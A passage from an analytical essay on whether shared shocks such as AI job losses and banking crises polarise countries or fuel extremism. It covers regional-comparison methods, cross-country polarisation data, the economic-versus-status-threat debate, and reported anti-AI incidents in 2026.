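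| A fall in AI investment causes a banking crisis | Conjecture |
| The far right gains after banking crises | Observed in rich democracies |
| AI job losses and a banking crisis together polarise people more than either would alone | Conjecture |

The last link could fail even if all the others held. In a deep slump, people might overlook AI and blame bankers and governments, as they had before. If the same companies had replaced workers and brought down the banks, those companies might also be a more obvious culprit than a machine.

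### Why workers might not unite

Balcazar doubts that AI will provoke anything like the Luddite revolt of 1811 to 1816, when English textile workers destroyed the machines that threatened their livelihoods. Those machines made many workers' skills obsolete at once, and the workers had little chance to retrain, so they had good reason to act together. AI replaces some workers but makes others more productive, and those who become more productive have less to gain from a protest and more to lose.

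Balcazar's example is an American production line, where an assembler earns about 70 per cent as much as a machine specialist. Suppose the specialist earns 100 a day and the assembler 70, and a one-day strike would get them both 85. The assembler would gain 15 a day and recover the lost wages in five days. The specialist would lose a day's pay and 15 a day after that. In Balcazar's view, workers like the assembler will therefore mobilise while those like the specialist stay at work, and this division will make redistribution harder to win.

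If that is right, AI could polarise workers while making a mass revolt less likely. But the argument depends on AI continuing to produce a large group of winners. Balcazar thinks it will, partly because of the halting problem, which no program can solve: determining, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This is a poor reason to expect human jobs to survive, because jobs rarely require anyone to solve that problem. If AI learned to do the specialist's work as well, the specialist and the assembler would be in much the same position as the Luddites.

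Americans across party lines already want more regulation of AI. In a University of Pennsylvania survey that Bove cites, 65 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate it, as did 53 per cent of Republicans and 73 per cent of independents. Some workers have also acted together. In May 2026, according to Garekar, members of a journalists' union won an arbitration case that forced the owner of the news website Politico to shut down two error-prone AI tools.

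Most office workers at risk don't have a union to do this for them. Garekar also describes the job losses as diffuse, unlike the factory closures that devastated the industrial Midwest. A clerk laid off by one company and a graduate turned down by another may never meet or learn that they have the same complaint.

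## How can one tell whether a shared shock changed a whole country?

If a banking collapse or a new technology affects nearly everyone in a country, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. Most studies of cause and effect instead compare places that a shock hit harder with places it hit less. *Shift-Share Designs in Political Science* (2026) cites such studies of robots, imports and government austerity. They can estimate the extra effect in the worst-hit places well, but the comparison removes any effect that the shock had everywhere. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

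### What a comparison of regions leaves out

Suppose that each region's polarisation in a given year follows this equation:

polarisation = *a* + *b* × the region's own exposure + *c* × national exposure + other national influences

Here *a* is a starting level that all regions share, *b* is the effect of a region's own exposure, and *c* is the effect of national exposure, which is the average across regions. National exposure affects every region, including any that the shock spared. Other national influences might include a war or a change of government. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides by the economist Benjamin Moll, uses an equation of the same form for government spending and regional output.

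To compare two regions in the same year, researchers subtract one region's equation from the other's. Everything that is the same in both cancels out:

difference in polarisation = *b* × difference in own exposure

This is the method's main attraction, because a war or a change of government can no longer distort the result. But *c* × national exposure is also the same in both regions, so it cancels out too. If exposure rises by 1 everywhere, polarisation rises by *b* + *c* across the country, but the regional comparison measures only *b*.

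In an invented example, a country has two regions of equal size and *b* is 2. A shock raises exposure by 0.5 in the North and 1.5 in the South, an average of 1. The table shows how much polarisation changes for three values of *c*.

| Value of *c* | North | South | Whole country | South minus North |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | +3 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | +4 | +6 | +5 | 2 |
| −2 | −1 | +1 | 0 | 2 |

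Exposure rose by 1 more in the South than in the North, and polarisation rose by 2 more, whatever the value of *c*. Comparing the regions would therefore give the same answer whether the country had become much more polarised or had not changed overall. If exposure had risen by 1 in both regions, the national effect would still be 2, 5 or 0, but there would be no difference between the regions to measure.

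In politics, *c* could easily be large. People in a spared town may read about layoffs elsewhere and fear they are next. A radical party that gains votes in the worst-hit places may pull the national government towards its positions, as Jobbik did in Hungary. But *c* could be negative, for example if the government paid relief nationwide or if people felt they were all in trouble together.

Between 1930 and 1932, the Nazi vote rose steeply even in German towns with no exposure to Danatbank. Comparing towns can't show how much of that rise, if any, came from the banking crisis's effect on the whole country rather than from unemployment, propaganda or other causes.

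Multiplying the regional effect by the country's total exposure gives a valid national figure only under strong assumptions, such as that the shock affected no region except through its own exposure. Moll's example is a 2013 study in which Autor, Dorn and Hanson used this method to estimate that import competition explained a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment.

The same problem arises when researchers compare individuals within one country at one election, as Anelli and colleagues did to estimate the effect of robots on votes.

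### Why a bigger survey doesn't solve it

Surveying more people or more towns makes the estimate of *b* more precise, but it barely improves the estimate of *c*, because each year provides only one national figure. *When Does N Buy Precision?* (2026) shows that the uncertainty about an effect common to everyone shrinks only with the square root of the number of time periods. A researcher with 40 years of data would need 160 in total to halve that uncertainty, even with a million respondents a year.

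Economists usually rely on theory to infer national responses from regional ones. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026) quotes the economists Nakamura and Steinsson, who wrote that this typically requires a complete model of how the economy fits together. A political model would have to specify how layoffs in one town affect voters in another, how parties respond and what the government does. Nobody has a model of all this that other researchers would accept.

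Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, propose a method that relies less on theory. Suppose increases in national military spending are known to raise spending in Virginia by a certain amount more than in Wisconsin. If spending and output in the two states diverge in the expected proportions, national military spending has probably increased, and the size of the divergence indicates by how much. The researchers can then look at what happened to the whole country after each increase.

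They tried this on two sets of American data. They learned relatively little about the national effect of government spending from annual state data, but with quarterly county data they found that rises in stock market wealth had large effects on national employment and wages. Data on polarisation are more like the annual state data, or worse, because many countries survey voters only at elections. Researchers would also need to know in advance which places a shock hits harder, and by how much.

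### Following one country through time

Comparing a country's national figures before and after a shock captures the effects of both *b* and *c*, but the shock's effect is hard to separate from those of everything else that happened over the same period.

The best-known study of this kind is *Polarized America* (2006), by the political scientists Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal. They used recorded votes to place members of the United States Congress on a left–right scale, and measured how far apart the two parties were. Over the twentieth century, the distance between the parties broadly followed income inequality. Both fell in the first half and rose from the 1970s. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal think inequality and party division influence each other, since a divided Congress finds it harder to pass the taxes and benefits that would reduce inequality.

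The match is striking, but it amounts to one long fall and one long rise. Other things followed a similar path, including the share of immigrants in the population, which McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal also discuss. Another possible cause is the realignment of the parties in the South after the civil rights era. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2024) cites research which finds that this realignment came at least partly from politicians' strategies rather than from changes in voters' views.

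Two things that both rise over time will look closely related even if neither affects the other. The figures in this example are invented.

| Period | Inequality | Change | Polarisation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | | 20 | |
| 2 | 41 | +1 | 23 | +3 |
| 3 | 44 | +3 | 24 | +1 |
| 4 | 45 | +1 | 27 | +3 |
| 5 | 48 | +3 | 28 | +1 |

The correlation between the levels of inequality and polarisation is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. But polarisation rose least in the periods when inequality rose most. Comparing changes instead of levels is a useful check, although it can miss an effect that takes decades to appear.

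Polarisation in Congress is also a poor guide to polarisation among the public. The parties in Congress had been moving apart for decades before Americans' survey answers began to spread out, so inequality could have divided politicians for decades without dividing voters.

A sudden shock is easier to study than a slow trend because researchers know when to look for a change. But they still have to rule out other causes. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and seven weeks later Americans elected their first black president. Anyone who finds that American politics changed after 2008 has to decide how much of the change to attribute to each event.

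Governments also respond to shocks, which can hide their effect on politics. Matthes and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in economics. If a government spends more whenever demand is weak, a simple comparison of spending and output makes the spending look less effective than it is. Similarly, a government that feared unrest might give the most help in the worst downturns, and severe hardship would then appear to have little effect on politics.

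### Comparing whole countries

Comparing countries brings *c* back into the estimate because national exposure differs between them. Suppose each unit of national exposure raises polarisation by 5 points in total. If exposure rises by 2 units in one country and 1 in another, polarisation rises by 10 points in the first and 5 in the second. Dividing the 5-point difference in polarisation by the 1-unit difference in exposure gives the correct total effect of 5 points per unit.

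If the first country also acquires a partisan television channel that adds another 4 points, the difference grows to 9 and the estimate is nearly twice the true effect. The error is worse when the shock hits both countries almost equally. If exposure rises by 1.5 in the first country and 1.4 in the second, the shock accounts for only 0.5 points of the difference in polarisation, and the television channel for 4. Dividing the total of 4.5 by the 0.1 difference in exposure gives an estimate of 45, nine times the true effect.

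Comparing countries is therefore useful only if the shock differs more between them than other causes do. The record of financial crises since 1870 meets this condition fairly well, because many of the crises struck different countries at different times. A shock that hits every rich country at once, as AI might, is much harder to study, because any effect that all the countries share cancels out when researchers compare them, just as *c* cancels out between regions.

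Boxell and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on whether polarisation has changed in the same direction across rich countries. They combined 149 surveys from 12 countries to follow affective polarisation over about four decades. In the United States, it rose from 27.4 points on the 100-point feeling thermometer in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. These figures exclude people who named a party only when the interviewer pressed them.

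The table shows the average change per decade, in points on the same scale.

| Country | Whole period | Before 2000 | Since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
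| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, polarisation rose in six countries and fell in the other six. Many of these trends are uncertain because some countries have few surveys. The rises in the United States and Denmark and the falls in Sweden and Germany are least likely to be due to chance. In a 2020 draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes more distinctive to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions, fitted the differences better than causes common to all rich countries.

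This is strong evidence against the idea that a shared economic change is the main cause of affective polarisation and works in the same way everywhere. It doesn't show that shared changes had no effect. Suppose globalisation added 3 points per decade in every country. The trends in the table would still occur if domestic causes added another 2.6 points in the United States, for a total rise of 5.6, and subtracted 6.7 points in Germany, for a net fall of 3.7.

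The figures since 2000 are more consistent with a shared cause, because polarisation rose in ten of the 12 countries. But the rise is clearly distinguishable from zero only in the United States, and the estimates for Switzerland, Japan and Sweden each rest on three surveys. The timing also doesn't identify the cause, because rich countries experienced both a financial crisis and the arrival of social media after 2000.

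Boxell and colleagues then compared trends in polarisation with trends in eight possible causes. Countries where inequality or trade grew faster did not polarise faster, nor did those where more people started getting their news online. The strongest match was with polarisation among politicians, followed by growth in the non-white share of the population.

These comparisons are weak evidence for any particular cause. If none of the eight possible causes mattered and they were unrelated to one another, there would still be about a one in twelve chance that at least one would look as closely related as polarisation among politicians did. Politicians may also be responding to hostility among voters instead of creating it. The comparisons found no link with inequality, but 12 countries are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

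### Newer evidence from more countries

Gidron, Adams and Horne's *How Ideology, Economics and Institutions Shape Affective Polarization in Democratic Polities* used election surveys from 20 democracies between 1996 and 2015 and found more intense affective polarisation where unemployment and inequality were high. Boxell and colleagues looked at trends over decades and did not find that countries with faster-growing inequality polarised faster. The two results can be consistent, because countries with high unemployment may differ from the others in many lasting ways.

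A country with more unequal incomes can still be less ideologically polarised than another. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) notes that the public is less ideologically polarised in the United States than in Sweden, although incomes are much more unequal in the United States. It also notes that many countries in Africa and Asia have no estimates of affective polarisation, so most of what researchers know about economic causes comes from rich democracies.

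Researchers can remove the effect of lasting differences between countries by testing whether each country changes when its own economy changes. *Increasingly polarized?* (2025) does this for perceived conflict between economic groups in 26 countries from 1987 to 2019. *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* (Mehlhaff, 2025) assembles estimates of both ideological and affective polarisation for 92 countries over 49 years, and uses them to study economic crises, among other topics.

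Data on 92 countries make it much easier to study crises that hit only some of them, but a shock that hits all of them in the same year is still only one event. Mehlhaff's figures also come from a statistical model that produces a smooth series for each country. Smoothing helps where surveys are scarce, but it may spread a sudden jump over several years and make the jump harder to match to a crisis.

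The overall measure can also hide a change that many countries share. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* covers 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. In most of the 12 countries, dislike of other parties became a more important part of affective polarisation relative to warmth towards one's own party. Feelings could therefore have become more negative in similar ways in countries where total polarisation changed differently.

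People's own impressions are not a reliable guide to whether a country has changed. In Germany, where Boxell and colleagues found the largest fall in affective polarisation, more than 81 per cent of people believe society is divided and about one in four see a very strong divide, according to MIDEM's *Political Polarization in Germany* (2026). The two findings measure different things, and Germans may be thinking of divisions over immigration or inequality that don't follow party lines. But a survey that asked people whether their country had become more divided would probably have missed the fall.

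Studies that follow individuals have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Economic Insecurity Increases Affective Polarization and Outgroup-Aversion* used repeated surveys of the same Dutch people to compare changes in feelings between those who became economically insecure and those who did not. It found that insecurity significantly increased affective polarisation. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between countries, but it again concerns *b*, because anything that changed all Dutch people's feelings equally cancels out.

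Polarisation may also have causes other than economic conditions. The review *The economy and affective polarization* finds that affective polarisation is consistently linked to both economic conditions and disputes over economic policy. Over the past decade, however, it has been more strongly linked to disputes over immigration and national identity.

### Economic hardship or status threat?

Donald Trump's election in 2016 led to a long dispute over whether economic or cultural grievances explained it. *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote* (Mutz, 2018) used a survey of the same Americans in October 2012 and October 2016. If hardship had won votes for Trump, people whose finances had worsened should have moved towards him more than others did.

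People who had lost income or a job, or who felt worse off, were no more likely than others to move towards the Republican candidate. Mutz found larger effects for what she considered signs of status threat. People moved towards Trump if they had come to prefer a more hierarchical society, or if they felt closer to him than to Hillary Clinton on trade and China. The candidates' changing positions on trade had the largest effect, raising the average voter's probability of choosing Trump by almost 5 percentage points.

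Mutz's conclusion depends heavily on treating opposition to trade as a sign of status threat. Morgan's *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) reanalysed her data and classified views on trade and China as economic, partly because Trump had presented both as threats to workers' jobs.

Morgan first tried to explain why white voters without a degree favoured Trump. They were 24 percentage points more likely than white graduates to choose him over Clinton, after adjusting for age, income and a few other characteristics. Adjusting for economic interests as well reduced the gap to 7 points, and adding views on immigration and foreign policy reduced it to 1 point. Adjusting for status threat instead reduced it to less than 1 point. Morgan called the comparison between the two explanations "probably a tie".

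Morgan also used the interviews from 2012 and 2016 to see what was associated with changes in how warmly people felt towards the Republican candidate. Economic interests accounted for 8.5 per cent of the variation and status threat for 3.5 per cent, even with views on immigration counted as status threat. But one economic question, about whether the nation's economy was getting better or worse, accounted for 7.9 per cent on its own. Morgan acknowledges that Trump's supporters may have been repeating his criticism of the economy when they answered it. If so, the apparent advantage of the economic explanation largely disappears.

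The data also have limits that affect both sides. Only 51 confirmed voters in the sample switched parties, 25 from Barack Obama to Trump and 26 from Mitt Romney to Clinton. A method that relies on changes leaves out people whose situation stayed the same. Of 55 voters who earned between $20,000 and $24,999 in 2012, 21 were still in that bracket four years later. Frustration at being stuck could have turned them towards Trump, but they contributed nothing to the estimated effect of income.

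In *Response to Morgan*, also from 2018, Mutz defended the original classification. She cited studies in which people's jobs and skills had little influence on their views about trade, while their racial attitudes and sense of national superiority had much more. Fiorina (2024), a political scientist, remarks of the exchange that one scholar may classify a variable as cultural while another classifies it as economic.

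Some opposition to trade may come from neither hardship nor fear of losing status. According to the studies Mutz cites, people judge trade mainly by what they think it does to the country as a whole. A retired teacher with a secure pension, for example, might oppose a trade deal because she believes it will close factories elsewhere in the country.

This matters for shared shocks because people may respond to the state of the nation more than to their own finances. Mutz notes that governing parties do better at elections when the national economy is growing, but that people whose own finances have improved are not reliably more likely to vote for them. In the earlier equation, *b* would be close to zero but *c* would not. Mutz's main analysis allows for a general shift between 2012 and 2016, so it can't show how much of that shift was economic. Her results are good evidence that personal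 hardship did not decide who moved towards Trump, but they leave open whether economic trouble affected voters in general.

### Tipping an election and explaining a movement

A shock can decide an election and still explain only a small part of the winner's support. In *Economic Insecurity and the Causes of Populism, Reconsidered*, Margalit (2019) argues that researchers often confuse whether a shock changed the result with how much of the support it explains. Margalit calls these "outcome significance" and "explanatory significance" in a VoxEU column, *Economic causes of populism*.

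A shock can change the result of a close vote without changing how most people vote. In the British referendum on leaving the European Union, Leave won 52 per cent of the vote, a margin of less than 4 percentage points. Economic damage from globalisation may have moved enough votes to change the result, but most people who voted Leave would have done so anyway. Margalit cites an estimate that if the surge in Chinese imports had been half as large, Trump's 2016 margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 1.7 points smaller, but he would have lost the state.

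Equitable Growth's *Countering right-wing populism* (2025) makes the same argument with European data. It cites a study of 25 countries in which economic insecurity accounted for about 7.4 per cent of the populist vote, including indirect effects. In ten European countries, economically insecure people typically made up 15 to 35 per cent of right-wing populist voters, depending on the country and the definition of insecurity. The essay argues that if a fifth of a party's voters are working class, working-class economic anxiety can explain at most a fifth of its support.

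How important a shock looks also depends on whether it is compared with a party's total support or its recent growth. Suppose a party rises from 10 to 15 per cent of the vote, and a recession accounts for 2 of the 5 extra points. The recession explains 13 per cent of the party's support but 40 per cent of its rise. The second figure is more relevant to whether economic pressure radicalised a population, because that question is about change.

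The limit of a fifth also applies only to people who are insecure themselves. A shared shock could make a secure office worker anxious about the future, or convince a pensioner that the government is incompetent, and neither would count as an economically insecure voter. Margalit accepts that hard times undermine trust in economic and political elites, and thinks the financial crisis was probably a trigger for populism but not its root cause. Since people can lose that trust without losing money, a count of insecure voters would miss much of the effect.

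## Does a change in general mood produce more extremists?

Even in a country under severe stress, few people support political violence and far fewer commit it. A shared shock could still enlarge both groups, because a slight change in how everyone feels can greatly increase the share of people at the extreme. This argument comes from medicine, and whether it applies to politics depends on how closely violence follows opinion.

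### Why one population has more illness than another

In 1985 the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose distinguished the reasons one person falls ill and a neighbour doesn't from the reasons one population has more illness than another. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* illustrates this with smoking. If everyone in a country had smoked the same amount for the same number of years, smoking could not explain why only some of them got lung cancer. Comparing the sick with the healthy would reveal differences in susceptibility, but not the effect of smoking. To see that effect, a researcher would have to compare the country with a population that smoked less.

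A study of who turns to extremism within one country could find that personality and friends explain all the differences between people, even if a recession had doubled the number of extremists, because everyone in the study lived through the recession. Regional comparisons miss the national effect of a shared shock for the same reason.

Rose also compared the blood pressure of middle-aged men in two groups, London civil servants and Kenyan nomads. The proportionate spread was about the same in both, but the whole London distribution was higher, so high blood pressure was common in London and absent among the nomads.

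Rose and Simon Day tested the idea more widely in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), using surveys of 52 populations in 32 countries. Populations with higher averages generally had a larger share of people at the unhealthy extreme. The correlation was 0.97 between average alcohol consumption and heavy drinking, and 0.85 between average blood pressure and how common high blood pressure was.

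Rose and Day suggested that the same might be true of football hooligans in a society where milder aggression is normal. *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys* (Razak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018) quotes them as writing that "the population as a whole disowns the tail of its own distribution". This is only an analogy for political extremism, since Rose and Day had data on drinking and blood pressure but none on hooligans.

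### How a small shift enlarges the tail

Suppose discontent among a country's 10 million adults follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and anyone at least 3 standard deviations above the original average counts as extreme. If the average rises by 0.2 standard deviations, the threshold is only 2.8 standard deviations above the new average. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 10 per cent, the threshold is 3/1.1, or about 2.73, new standard deviations above the average.

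| Change | Distance from average to threshold | Share beyond it | Number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.135% | 13,500 |
| Average rises by 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.26% | 25,600 |
| Spread grows by 10% | 2.73 | 0.32% | 31,900 |
| Both | 2.55 | 0.55% | 54,600 |

A modest shift of 0.2 raises the share of people above the old average from 50 to 58 per cent, but it nearly doubles the share in the tail. The wider spread more than doubles the share in the tail without moving the average.

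These figures depend on the bell shape holding out to the extreme, which is hard to check because a survey of 2,000 people would include only about three from the original tail. If the distribution had a sharper peak and fatter tails (a Laplace distribution), 0.72 per cent of people would start beyond the same threshold. A shift of 0.2 would raise that share to 0.95 per cent, an increase of a third.

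The calculation for the average also assumes that everyone moves by the same amount. Rose expected populations to move more or less as a whole, but he compared different countries rather than following one country through time. In *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, Penman and Johnson (2006) argue that body weight has not behaved this way. Between 1990 and 2003, the distribution among Mississippi adults stretched out at the heavy end, while the light end moved much less. Average weight and obesity still rose together, with a correlation of 0.93.

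The average level of discontent can rise because a few people become much more discontented while everyone else stays the same. If 98 people in a hundred stay at 5 on a scale of discontent and two go from 5 to 10, the average rises to 5.1. Someone who assumed that a slight rise in everyone's discontent had produced the two extremists would be wrong, because the change in those two people caused the whole rise in the average. Political anger might well grow this way, since people who are already angry may seek out others who agree with them.

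The two ends of a distribution can also behave differently. Razak and colleagues studied the weight of 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries. A country's average weight accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how many women were overweight, but only about 40 per cent in how many were severely underweight. If moods behaved the same way, an economic recovery could improve most people's mood without doing much for the most desperate.

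*The ABC Model* (McCauley, 2020) gives some evidence on how political opinions move, from internet polls of American Muslims in 2016. Between January and June, the share who saw the war on terrorism as a war against Islam fell from 47 to 30 per cent. The share who thought violence against civilians was often or sometimes justified in defence of Islam fell only from 10 to 8 per cent. If both answers had reflected one bell curve moving as a whole, the second figure should have dropped to about 4 per cent. The questions may measure different attitudes, but that would also be a problem for the bell-curve analogy, which treats sympathy and support for violence as points on a single scale.

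### Why the number of attacks is a poor guide

If extremists became more common, one might expect more attacks. But attacks are so rare that chance alone makes the yearly number jump about.

Suppose a country averages five attacks a year, and each happens independently of the others. The number in any one year then follows the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events. Nine or more attacks would occur in about 7 per cent of years. Newspapers would report nine attacks as an 80 per cent rise, even though the underlying rate had not changed.

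A real increase can be just as easy to miss. If the average mood shifted by 0.2 and attacks rose in proportion to the tail, the expected number per year would rise from 5 to about 9.5, but a given year would still have a 40 per cent chance of eight or fewer. The difference would be much clearer over five years, with about 47 attacks expected instead of 25, but many other things would have changed by then.

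Real attacks are also not independent. One can inspire another, which makes clusters more likely, so a year with nine attacks is even weaker evidence of a change in the public mood than the 7 per cent figure implies.

In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organisation in Washington, published a report on a trend in left-wing attacks in the United States. Jensen and Cooter (2025), in *Correctly Assessing U.S. Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence*, replied that the report had fatal analytic flaws and risked supporting false narratives about political violence.

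### Holding an extreme opinion and acting on it

The main objection to applying Rose's argument to terrorism is that a person can hold very extreme opinions without attacking anyone, whereas anyone with very high blood pressure has hypertension by definition.

This is why McCauley and Moskalenko rank opinions and actions in two separate pyramids. In 2008, McCauley combined them in a single pyramid, with sympathisers at the bottom and terrorists at the top, but he now considers that a mistake.

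Far more people justify jihadist violence than take part in jihadist activity. In polls that McCauley and Moskalenko cite, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who had taken part in jihadist activity. If 500 had taken part, they would equal 1 per cent of those who justified the violence.

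The share of extremists who act can therefore matter as much as the size of the tail. In the invented country of 10 million, if 1 per cent of the original 13,500 extremists acted, that would be 135 people. After the average shifted by 0.2, the same share would be 256 people. But if the share fell to 0.53 per cent, perhaps because of better policing, the number would still be 135.

Whether someone acts on extreme views may depend on whom they meet. McCauley describes a Jordanian doctor, al-Balawi, who spent months promoting jihad online without doing anything violent. Jordanian intelligence officers then forced him to contact militants in Pakistan. Once he had the means and the opportunity, he carried out an attack that killed several senior CIA officers.

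Attackers may also come from outside the tail. Rose pointed out that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. In his example, mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, but they had about half of the affected babies because they had most of the babies overall. If each of the 13,500 extremists had a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking someone, and everyone else had a 1 in 5 million chance, the expected number of attackers would be about 1.4 among the extremists and 2 among everyone else. A change in general mood could then increase violence without enlarging the tail, for instance by making lawbreaking seem more acceptable to people with moderate views.

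Lone attackers are harder to fit into the two pyramids because no group draws them in. McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that many resemble school attackers, with a grievance, few friends and often depression. Others feel compelled to act because they care intensely about the victims of some injustice. McCauley notes that lone attackers often leave manifestos giving a political grievance as their reason, and he criticises a rival model because it implies that grievances drive only opinions. For a few people, opinion may lead to action fairly directly.

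The separation between opinion and action also has a practical use. McCauley reports that British parole officers working with people convicted of terrorism-related offences have found it useful to stop disputing the offenders' grievances and instead discuss whether violence helps the people it is meant to help. If that works, a government can reduce violence even when it can't improve the public mood.

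### Many grievances and few attackers

Hundreds of millions of people have some reason to worry about AI, but by the spring of 2026 only a few had been accused of violence over it. Scholars of terrorism who think AI is creating the conditions for political violence call this the base-rate challenge. A theory that explains violence by mass grievance seems to predict mass revolt, which has not happened.

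They reply that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient, relying partly on the psychologist Fathali Moghaddam's "staircase to terrorism". *Conspiratorial misogyny and the radicalization continuum* describes nearly everyone as staying on the ground floor, with a general sense of grievance, while only a tiny number climb to the top. Widespread resentment over AI would put more people on the ground floor, but other mechanisms would have to move a few of them towards violence.

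This reply resolves an obvious contradiction but makes the theory hard to test. A necessary condition that nearly everyone meets can't help predict who will attack, and it doesn't imply that doubling the number of aggrieved people would double the number of attackers. A political grievance may not always be necessary either, since McCauley lists people who joined militant groups for love, for status or to escape loneliness.

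Rose's distinction is a better defence. A shared grievance could raise the number of attacks in a country without explaining why one person attacked and a neighbour did not. The evidence would be a higher rate of attacks in times or places with more grievance, but small numbers again make that hard to establish.

### When nobody seems responsible

The same scholars argue that harm caused by AI has an unusual feature, which they call the accountability gap. Many people contribute to an automated decision, but no one person clearly made it. A worker may lose her job to software even though no executive singled her out. An algorithm may reject a benefits claim because of choices its designers made months earlier, knowing nothing about the claimant.

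The lack of a clear culprit may not make violence less likely. The argument is that people need someone to blame before they can turn discontent into action, so they look for a substitute. They may direct their anger at the most visible representative of AI, such as a well-known executive, a local politician or a building. People may also feel that official channels are closed to them if the technology spreads faster than regulators and courts can respond.

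This is plausible, and it fits the German banking crisis of 1931, when the Nazis made extra gains only in towns that relied on the bank the public blamed.

The accountability gap is so far only a theory. It could explain either peace or violence, depending on whether people find someone or something else to blame. AI may also not be very distinctive in this respect. No single person is responsible for a bank's losses on thousands of bundled mortgages either, and people could blame the leaders of AI companies, who are unusually famous and some of whom have predicted mass job losses themselves. An experiment could help test the theory by telling some people that a manager had cut a job and others that an automated system had recommended the cut, then asking whom they blamed and how angry they were.

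### Hard times and political violence

The classic evidence that hardship causes violence comes from lynching in the American South. In *Minor Studies of Aggression* (1940), the psychologists Carl Hovland and Robert Sears compared the number of lynchings each year from 1882 to 1930 with the value of cotton. Mobs tended to lynch more black people in years when an acre of cotton was worth less relative to its trend (a correlation of −0.67). Hovland and Sears concluded that people frustrated by economic loss were attacking a group that had not caused it.

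Green, Glaser and Rich (1998), in *From Lynching to Gay Bashing*, extended the data into the 1930s and found that the relationship disappeared. The Depression devastated cotton farming, but lynchings did not rise as the theory predicted. The researchers also found no reliable link between unemployment and hate crimes in New York City between 1987 and 1995. They suggested that anger caused by frustration may fade quickly, and that no prominent politicians were blaming the victims for the state of the economy.

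*Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) compared 129 Hezbollah militants who died in action with the general Lebanese population. Of the militants, 28 per cent came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and 47 per cent had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 per cent. This is good evidence that poorer people were not more likely to become militants. But the comparison is within one country, so hardship across Lebanon could still have increased the total number of militants. The paper also compared countries, and found that poorer ones did not produce more terrorists after adjusting for differences in civil liberties.

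Studies of far-right crime in Germany disagree about whether it is linked to unemployment. Krueger and Pischke (1997) found no link between local unemployment and attacks on foreigners after reunification once they had allowed for the difference between east and west. Falk, Kuhn and Zweimüller (2011), in *Unemployment and Right-Wing Extremist Crime*, used monthly police figures for each state and found more far-right crime where unemployment was higher. They attributed most of the gap in far-right crime between east and west to unemployment.

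*Climate of Hate* (Rees et al., 2019) compared unemployment in 2016 with far-right votes and crimes against refugees in 2017 across nearly all of Germany's 401 districts. Where unemployment was higher, the far-right Alternative for Germany won a larger share of the vote and the police recorded more far-right crimes per resident. The 2,211 recorded crimes ranged from graffiti to homicide, so most of them may well have been less serious than terrorism.

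Rees and colleagues also tested whether attitudes explained the link. People in districts with more unemployment were more likely to feel that their group was getting less than it deserved, and people who felt this way held more extreme right-wing views. But adding these attitudes barely improved the predictions of votes or crimes.

That seems to support separating opinion from action, but the survey was probably too small to tell. It had 1,506 respondents, about four per district, which is too few to show much about a district's mood. The study also compares districts at one point in time, and districts with high unemployment differ from others in many ways.

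Economic conditions have no consistent effect on political violence. The clearer cases of an effect involve mass disorder, such as the Swing riots or the unrest after interwar banking crises. There is much less evidence that a general downturn produces more lone attackers or terrorist groups.

### Anti-AI violence in 2026

The incidents of 2026 are a weak test of the economic claim, because few seem to have been about money. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, describes several cases he considers anti-technology extremism. The table gives the motives that investigators or researchers have reported, though many details remain allegations.

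| Incident | Reported or alleged motive |
|---|---|
| Attack on an AI executive's home in San Francisco, April | Fear that AI would cause human extinction |
| Attack on a city councillor's home in Indianapolis, April | Opposition to a local data centre |
| Sabotage in central France, April | Hostility to technology, allegedly by an anarchist cell |
| Alleged terrorist plot in Rome, shortly before | Hostility to technology, influenced by the "Unabomber" Ted Kaczynski |
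| Sabotage in Berlin, earlier in the year | Hostility to technology, by a group that had sabotaged Tesla in 2024 |

None of these cases is known to involve someone taking revenge for a job lost to AI. The person accused of the San Francisco attack had allegedly written that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. That fear may grow as AI becomes more capable, even if unemployment stays low. Counting the attack as a result of economic stress would make the economic explanation look stronger than it is.

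Local disputes are harder to classify, because residents may oppose a data centre for its noise or water use but may also expect it to raise their electricity bills. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* lists economic anxiety among the sources of opposition to AI, along with environmental damage and surveillance.

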